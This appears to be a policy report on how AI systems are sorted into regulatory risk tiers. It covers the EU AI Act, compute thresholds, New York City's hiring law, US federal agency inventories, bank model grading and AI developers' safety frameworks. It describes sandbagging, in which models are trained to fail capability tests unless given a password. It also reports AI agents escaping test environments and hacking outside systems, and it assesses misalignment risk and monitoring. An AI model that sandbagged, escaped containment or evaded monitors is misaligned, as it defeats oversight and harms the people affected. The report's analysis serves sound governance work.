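Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, looked for weaknesses in the AI Act as a security tester would in software. They collected strategies that save a company money and obey the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion.

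Their taxonomy follows the order in which a company would meet the rules. A company can try to escape the Act altogether, for example by putting a human between the AI and the decision and arguing that the tool no longer acts autonomously. Or it can claim an exemption, such as the ones for research and open-source software. If neither works, it can still aim for a lighter class, and these strategies bear most directly on tier assignment:

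| Strategy | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Sell a teaching tool as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use | The draft guidelines look at how the company presents the product |
| Narrowing | Describe the intended use so narrowly that customers become responsible for everything else | The description must match the advertising |
| Benchmark shopping | Publish only the tests on which the model looks weak | The Commission can use other tests |
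| Sandbagging | Train the model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities | Testers need enough access to bring out its full ability |
| Compute gaming | Stay under 10^25 by copying the abilities of a larger model into a smaller one | The Commission can designate the smaller model |
| Limiting changes | Steer a high-risk system with prompts instead of retraining it, so that the customer does not count as its new provider | Changing what a system is for can also make the customer its provider |

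Sandbagging is technically feasible. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to perform poorly on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a password. They compare this behavior to that of Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

Companies' motive for avoiding the rules is less certain than their ability to do so. Some estimates suggest that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. But these figures predate most of the duties, and banks' estimates of compliance costs turned out to be several times higher than their behavior implied. A cost of €400,000 gives a company with one modest product good reason to look for an exemption, but a developer that spends hundreds of millions on a training run has little reason to risk a fine to save that amount.

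Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that they have little evidence from AI. They rely mostly on analogies from other fields, such as a carmaker that removed the seats from imported vehicles so that they would count as light trucks. The taxonomy is best read as a list of things an authority should check, and it does not show which are common.

EU officials have since responded to several of these avoidance tactics. Besides the rules on general products and linked systems, the draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). A company could still put a human in the loop and claim that its tool is not AI, though that is harder to argue about a modern language model. The guidelines do much less about sandbagging and benchmark shopping, because these concern test results, and countering them requires an examiner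 who can rerun the tests, however the guidelines are worded.

### How well compute and revenue track risk

When EU legislators set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data, so training compute was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Developers now have other ways to add ability, and a compute threshold captures some of them better than others.

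Later training, in which a developer improves a finished model by rewarding good answers, is the easiest for laws to cover. California's definition includes it, along with any other substantial modification. The AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, and an explanatory passage in the Act mentions fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^24 to improve it, the total exceeds the EU threshold.

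Compute thresholds are harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a large model, has it answer millions of questions, and trains a small model on the answers. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^25 operations and the small one 10^24, including generating the answers. The small model may be nearly as good at the tasks that matter, but it is at only a tenth of the 10^25 threshold unless regulators also count the computing used to train the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. California's law has no such clause, although a company that trained the large model would still be a frontier developer if that model took more than 10^26 operations.

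A threshold based on training compute cannot account for computation at run time. If a user lets a model try a task 100 times and keeps the best answer, the model may solve tasks it would usually fail, even though its training compute is unchanged. An overseer could partly address this by testing models with as much run-time compute as a determined attacker would use.

Training compute can still be known early and is fairly easy to check. It also works better for ruling models out than for ranking them, since a model trained with a thousandth of the threshold is unlikely to be among the most capable unless it was distilled from one of them. These points support using compute as a first filter, as Bommasani and colleagues suggested, with other tests to catch what it misses.

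Revenue is a less direct measure of danger. It shows whether a company can afford compliance and, loosely, how many people use its products. But a laboratory with nothing on sale has no revenue, however capable its models are. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, which investors can easily fund. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product on sale.

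### How many developers are just below the thresholds

Nobody can count these developers precisely, because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. For open models it can often be estimated as six times the number of parameters in use at each step, times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Developers' own technical reports from 2024 and 2025 give these results:

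| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 |

At least four significant developers had therefore released a leading model that used 30% to 50% of the training compute at which the EU sets its threshold. All four were Chinese. Shortages of advanced chips and a preference for efficient designs explain this at least as well as a wish to avoid the AI Act. These models are now more than a year old, and their successors may well have passed 10^25 FLOP. The estimates also leave out later training.

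More developers were probably between the EU threshold and the American one. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and only a handful of them were thought to exceed 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds, at 38% of the American one, according to figures its developer published. Probably fewer than ten companies pass 10^26 but earn less than $500 million, since few companies without large revenues have raised enough money for such a training run. There may be none, but published accounts are not enough to confirm this.

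A fixed threshold will also cover many more models as the industry grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If the threshold stays where it is, the European Commission will have to spread its experts more thinly and cover some models that are far behind the leaders.

### Tiering companies instead of models

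In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose setting the threshold by company instead of by model. The main duties would apply only to large developers, which a law could identify by something like their annual spending on AI research and development.

Part of their case for a spending test is that a rule based on any property of a single model is easily outdated. If better ability comes from distillation or run-time computation, lawmakers will have to keep redefining which models count, whereas the companies at the frontier will still spend the most. A spending test also does not cover start-ups and universities, even if a cheaper training method lets them build a model that would once have been regulated.

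They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves across all its models. Weak security could let thieves take any of them. Managers might ignore warnings from staff, or let an unreleased model do research without enough checks. An examiner who looks at one model at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss that the company is poorly run. Bank supervision supports this point, because examiners assess a bank's management and controls as a whole instead of approving its loans individually.

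A spending test would miss dangerous models built by small developers until it was too late. DeepSeek is the usual example, and a modest laboratory could train a specialized biological model for far less than a frontier chatbot costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is therefore most convincing for dangers that only the largest developers can create, and weakest for abilities that become cheap soon after someone first achieves them.

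Spending is also open to dispute. A company could record research costs as ordinary engineering, or pay a partner to do the work. Lawmakers can count affiliates together, as California does with revenue, but that would not cover an independent partner. Unless the law specified what kind of research counts, a large retailer that spends heavily on AI for its warehouses could meet the spending threshold even if its AI were far from the frontier.

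A law could place a company under supervision if it spends enough or if one of its models is dangerous enough. Company-level duties could cover security, internal use and the treatment of staff concerns, while testing duties would depend on the model. Such a law would cover more companies than California's, and officials would need two sets of figures instead of one.

### Models used only inside a company

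A model can do harm before its developer releases it. The developer may use it to write code or run experiments, and thieves can steal it. Laws that apply only after a product's release are badly suited to this stage.

California's law partly covers AI models before release. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and large frontier developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do not have to publish a report on a model until they release it.

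The EU's position is less clear. The duties on general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore train a powerful model, keep it for its own research and sell only a distilled version trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Each step might be lawful, and the developer would have none of these duties for the more dangerous model.

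The Act also has two exclusions for research. One covers AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. This is a poor fit for a company that plans to sell its models, though Yew and colleagues point out that it does not clearly rule out commercial research. They also warn that data or models from exempt projects can end up in products. The other exclusion is broader and covers any research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions.

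A dispute over these provisions may soon reach a formal decision. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the research exemption exempts such tests from the law.

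The companies' best argument is that they were testing before release and nobody intended to test in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an agent that escapes from a simulation does not obviously fit that definition. But the people whose systems it hacked were not part of a simulation. If the exclusion for pre-release testing applied, a company could gain legal protection by failing to contain its test, even though the Act would have covered a planned test on the same outside systems.

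The Commission can also point out that the exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so it does not protect tests of a model that the company was already selling. Providers of models with systemic risk must address risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. They must also notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will pass the threshold, which can be months before release. These duties would make little sense if everything before release were outside the law. But they fall on providers, and a company that never releases a particular model may not be its provider.

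The outcome probably depends on which models the companies were testing and whether they had already released them. Even if the Commission won, the general exclusion for research before release would remain. A ruling about a test that escaped the company would not necessarily cover a model that stays inside and causes harm there. EU legislators could close that gap by applying the main safety duties from the start of training, the point California uses to decide who is a frontier developer.

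## Records of how AI users classify their own systems

Legal texts show how an organization could place its AI in a lighter tier. New York City employers, US federal agencies and others have been classifying the AI they use for several years, and their records show what they decided. Their reasons are harder to find, since the public record can look the same whether an organization chose the lighter tier because the definition was unclear or because the stricter tier was inconvenient.

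### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year, these employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

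The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Suppose two employers use the same tool. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and work experience 30% each. The second gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and experience 33%. Only the first needs an audit, and outsiders can't see the weights.

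In late 2023, 155 student investigators searched for what employers had posted. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit. These figures can't be turned into a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers used a tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence:

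| Reason the search found nothing | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to post it | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
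| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit. Some employers told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt an employer from the law. These employers may have misread a complicated test by honest mistake or because the misreading suited them.

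There is better evidence that employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not publish it. Those employers knew they were covered, so an unclear definition cannot explain why they didn't publish. They may have feared a discrimination lawsuit more than a city fine of up to $1,500 a day. The auditors' accounts don't show how common it was for employers to withhold audits.

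A longer search, up to November 2024, found 116 audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all such software scores people, so the gap is a reason to investigate but does not measure evasion.

New York's state comptroller later audited how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in its review of 32 companies. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline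 never reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its methods were unlikely to detect it.

All 32 companies in the comptroller's comparison had published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed defects in the audits it read, but it reveals almost nothing about employers that had decided the law did not cover them. To learn how many of those employers were wrong, the city would have to examine how some that posted nothing use their tools. The department agreed to use more interviews and demonstrations but refused to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. It may reconsider, because a new commissioner has since taken a more aggressive approach,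 with more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

### US federal agencies

Federal agencies also classify their own AI, but they publish much more about it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires them to list their AI uses every year and mark the "high-impact" ones. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The agency must then test the AI, assess and monitor its effects, train the staff who use it and let people appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet these requirements or stop using the AI.

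The 2025 inventories list about 3,600 uses, of which 445 are high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The share varies enormously. These counts come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that compiles OMB's data:

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
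| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA explains that most of its uses are still in research. The gap between the two health agencies is harder to explain. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its high-impact uses include help with reading colonoscopy results, while Health and Human Services does more research and administration. That could account for much of the difference, but a ratio of more than 100 to one suggests that the agencies also interpret the definition differently. The inventories don't show which interpretation is right.

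Changes over time are also ambiguous, because the definition narrowed. The Biden administration's version covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome, whereas the current one covers only AI that is a principal basis for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 in the stricter class, moved 32 out and moved eight in. More than half of the downgrades cited the "principal basis" test. Honest mistakes alone should not produce this imbalance, but a narrower definition would, so the imbalance is not clear evidence of deliberate under-classification.

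Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presume are high-impact but that the agencies judged were not. That is about one for every four uses they marked as high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). She thinks it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for it. Testing only whether AI is part of a decision would leave less room for argument, but it would cover many minor uses.

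The federal test, like New York City's, depends on how much weight people give to the output. That weight can change even if the software does not. An official who checks every recommendation in the first month may accept nearly all of them a year later, and the use would then belong in the stricter class.

### Labels that changed near the deadline

Some federal agencies reclassified AI uses just as the safeguards for high-impact uses became mandatory. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. Veterans Affairs supplied the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses but moved four others back to development or retired them, which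 exempted them from the requirements.

The timing alone doesn't show bad faith, since a deadline gives officials a reason to recheck old labels. A general office assistant probably never belonged in the high-impact class. OMB also asked agencies to retire tools that cannot meet the requirements.

Some later changes at the Department of Homeland Security are more troubling. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the border agency downgraded a tool for checking travelers' identity without giving a reason and deleted its earlier entries about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" status, although the department said the tool had become operational in September 2025. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. By contrast, the department did explain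 another downgrade, saying the system was only an advanced search function for visa records. It also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact.

A written reason lets outsiders judge whether a downgrade is plausible. When an agency gives no reason and removes the safeguard entries, the public can't tell whether it was correcting the classification or avoiding oversight, even if the agency's internal files would show which.

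Agencies rarely use waivers, the official way to avoid a safeguard. An agency's chief AI officer can grant one after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires the agency to report the waiver within 30 days and publish a summary. One of the few waivers that FedScoop found was for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the Department of Energy did not class the tool as high-impact.

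The small number of waivers probably doesn't mean that the safeguards are easy to meet. Under the similar 2024 rules, OMB gave agencies an extra year to comply for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. In practice, changing a label can take less public explanation than getting a waiver, which gives agencies a reason to relabel.

OMB also excludes some AI from the inventories. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not file them, and other agencies can leave out most basic and applied research. Agencies may also report common office uses, such as summarizing long reports, as a single entry unless a use is high-impact. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it relies on the same judgment about which uses are high-impact. A tool that is harmless when it summarizes policy papers could determine whether someone gets a benefit when it summarizes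 disability claims.

Officials agree so little on how to classify AI that some of the disagreement among users must be honest. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A month earlier, the government's personnel office had advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact class, as FedScoop reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet ICE had labeled its own résumé-screening tool high-impact before retiring it. The EU would classify a tool that scores applicants as high-risk, while in New York City the classification would depend on how much weight the score carries.

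### Canada's questionnaire

Canada tries to leave less to judgment. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a new system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials answer about 100 questions on things like the people affected, the data and whether the effects can be reversed. The answers produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, that puts the system in one of four levels:

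| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system |
| II | 26–50% | The system |
| III | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | A person |

Planned safeguards can lower a system's risk score. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from that score. A system with a raw score of 55% can drop from Level III to Level II, where it may decide cases without a person. The deduction rewards good safeguards, but they may later weaken, as Black and Baldwin warned about well-managed firms.

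Departments must publish their assessments, and most published assessments are at Level I or II. For example, Canada's immigration department assigned Level II to a system that sorts visitor visa applications and approves part of the assessment in routine cases. Officers still make any decision to refuse. Outsiders can read the answers in an assessment and dispute specific ones, which they cannot do when an employer in New York City posts nothing.

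But an outsider can't easily check whether the answers are true, and a department that wants Level II can see which answers would get it there. An auditor could look for scores bunched just below 50%, but with only a few dozen published assessments, that pattern could be due to chance.

The questionnaire also doesn't help if a department never fills it in. Canada's first public register of government AI, launched in late 2025, lists more than 400 systems, many times the number of published assessments. Many of these systems make no decisions about people, and others predate the requirement, so the difference doesn't show how many assessments are missing.

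### Classifying systems under the draft EU rules

All these organizations had something to gain from a lighter tier. But classification can remain uncertain even when the people doing it do not have to comply with the result. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, sorted 106 business uses of AI under the draft AI Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

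The institute worked closely with companies that wanted clearer rules, so it had some reason to draw attention to unclear cases. It also chose the systems to cover different business departments, and they do not represent all AI in Europe. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every questionable classification as evasion.

The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because legislators later changed the high-risk list and exempted some listed systems, and the Commission's draft guidelines address many of the remaining questions. Reclassifying the same 106 systems under the current text would show how much of the uncertainty these changes removed.

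In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organizations about their AI. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. An unassessed system escapes the stricter duties, just as a system placed in too low a risk class does.

### Models inside banks and insurers

Banks were grading their models long before these AI laws. Since 2011, US supervisors have told them to check models more thoroughly the more they matter to the business, and to have them checked by people who did not build them. This guidance covers many more models than those used to calculate capital requirements, including models for detecting fraud and approving loans.

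The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They must keep a list of all their models and grade each by its importance and complexity. A simple formula that sets interest rates for two million customers may deserve a higher grade than a complex language model that sorts internal mail, because more depends on the formula. Models with higher grades receive more thorough and frequent checks.

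The department that wants to use a model has a reason to prefer a low grade, since a thorough review can delay a launch by months. But under SS1/23, independent reviewers inside the bank should reassess the grade when they review the model, and the bank's auditors and outside supervisors can then check their work. New York City employers face no comparable check unless the city investigates them.

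In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in importance and 16% as high. The survey did not test these ratings. The large share of low ratings could mean that firms start with simple, safe uses, or that they underrate risky ones. Supervisors would have to rate a sample of uses themselves to tell these explanations apart.

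The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ask banks to map their AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions checks, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The article relies on three unnamed sources, who said that examiners were gathering information instead of restricting particular uses. Examiners can see a bank's internal list of models and ask why the bank gave each one its grade. They can judge much better than the public whether a bank disagrees about a grade honestly or because it is convenient, but their findings are usually confidential.

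A bank also has its own reasons to grade some models accurately, because it loses money if, for example, a credit model underestimates defaults. But if the same model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one neighborhood, those borrowers bear most of the harm and the bank may never notice. A bank can therefore grade a model honestly by its importance to the bank and still set the grade too low for the risk to customers.

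In a 2023 bulletin, the association of US state insurance regulators told insurers to match their controls to the harm that AI could do to consumers. About half the states have adopted the bulletin. In its 2025 opinion on AI, EIOPA likewise asked insurers to consider the effect on customers. The opinion covers systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as those that price car insurance. The Act does class individual pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk.

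Insurers still assign the grades, and supervisors usually see the reasoning only when they ask for it. Random checks of these grades are as useful as random checks of the lowest tier of firms, because the models an insurer has graded wrongly or conveniently are most likely to be among its lowest-graded ones. Supervisors can also compare their own grades with the reasons the insurer recorded at the time to see whether it overlooked a risk or knew about it and chose the low grade anyway.

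## How AI developers classify their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models classify their own models by risk, as banks do, but each company also writes the classification rules and can change them.

A developer's safety framework is a set of rules that works as a tier system. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a known biological weapon, and describes a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Staff test each new model for the ability, and the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security against theft.

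Capability tests are much less conclusive than a bank's balance sheet. A model that fails easy biology questions is probably below the threshold, but one that answers hard questions may still be little help in a laboratory. As models improve, they pass the tests that used to rule out danger, so developers have to rely more on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much as the higher tier would have required.

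The three leading companies' frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 (OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026) | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Include known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, and automated AI research | "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels", plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
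| Who decides | The company | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Outside challenge | A trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Four outside assessors work inside the company | Limited |
| What it publishes | System cards, and risk reports with redactions | Test findings for each major model | The framework and safety reports on its models |

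OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well, even if it does not plan to release the model. The internal safety group can recommend a delay, but AINews reports that company leaders make the final decision.

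Google cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal body approves a documented argument that the model is safe, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The Substack analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but its governance section thin.

Of the three companies, Anthropic gives outsiders the most formal role. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. But outside evaluators cannot overrule any of the three companies' decisions about a model's tier.

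### Two decisions about biological weapons

In September, Anthropic published a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 5.5. The company treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns existing weapons. In November, it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

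Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company's strong biological safeguards by citing "concerning results" in trials of how much models help people, along with possible attempts at misuse that the company blocked (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Other evidence of real-world help is weaker. In a randomized trial published in February, Hong and colleagues found that access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether 153 novices could complete a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The trial suggests that Anthropic introduced its safeguards as a precaution, before anyone had firm evidence of harm, but it does not show that Opus 5.5 is harmless, because current models are much stronger than those tested.

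By September, Anthropic could treat another model as having crossed the lower threshold without taking on many new duties, because it had run filters against biological misuse since May 2025. Crossing the higher threshold would require protections the company may not have built yet. A company therefore has more reason to resist the higher classification, although that doesn't mean Anthropic's classification was wrong.

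Novel weapons are also harder to test for, because testers have no existing design to check a model's answers against. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes at length about each major model, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

A model can be in the right tier and still lack that tier's safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). About 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but often too loosely to stop even the less sophisticated attackers the filters were meant to block. A software setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed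 the problem.

Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the model's defenses. The company disclosed this itself and downgraded its February verdict on these risks. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had put its models in the right tier, and not whether the filters were running, would have missed the gap.

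### METR's review of the misalignment rating

Anthropic's risk reports rate the danger from all its models together. One danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to July 15. It argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would probably have been discovered, and that monitoring and security would probably limit the harm from narrower problems.

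METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company commented.

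METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An argument from limited ability weakens as models get stronger, whereas good safeguards could keep working. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

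They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. This fits the finding from banking that examiners contribute most when they have information outsiders lack.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and, in summarizing it, had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic from the report alone, but that it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

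In both reviews, METR therefore accepted the rating but rejected much of the argument for it. These findings are reassuring about the models of that time, but much less reassuring about Anthropic's ability to recognize a model that belongs in a higher tier.

### How independent the check is

In September Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the evaluator METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that the research center it works from also hosts some of those employees.

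The objection about authority is the strongest. Bank examiners can demand changes, and a bank cannot send them away. METR can only publish its findings, and the terms of its evaluations have sometimes limited even that. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), it worked unpaid, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and let the company review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text.

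Some of this has since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the promised access, and set out conditions for independence, such as holding no equity in Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors and set out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. METR also tells its readers more than bank examiners usually tell the public.

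Better access won't fully solve the problem that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises, because AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A bank examiner can compare a loan file with accounting rules, but METR has no such standard to apply, so it has to judge whether an argument is convincing.

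### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is closer to a numerical one. In April the company clarified that AI would have to double the rate at which AI capabilities improve to meet it, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company added in the private version that exceeding this factor overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

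METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Most of the team thought that, on tasks with clear goals, the rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On those estimates, AI alone raised the rate to 1.8 times its earlier level, which is below two, but the uncertainty is far larger than the gap.

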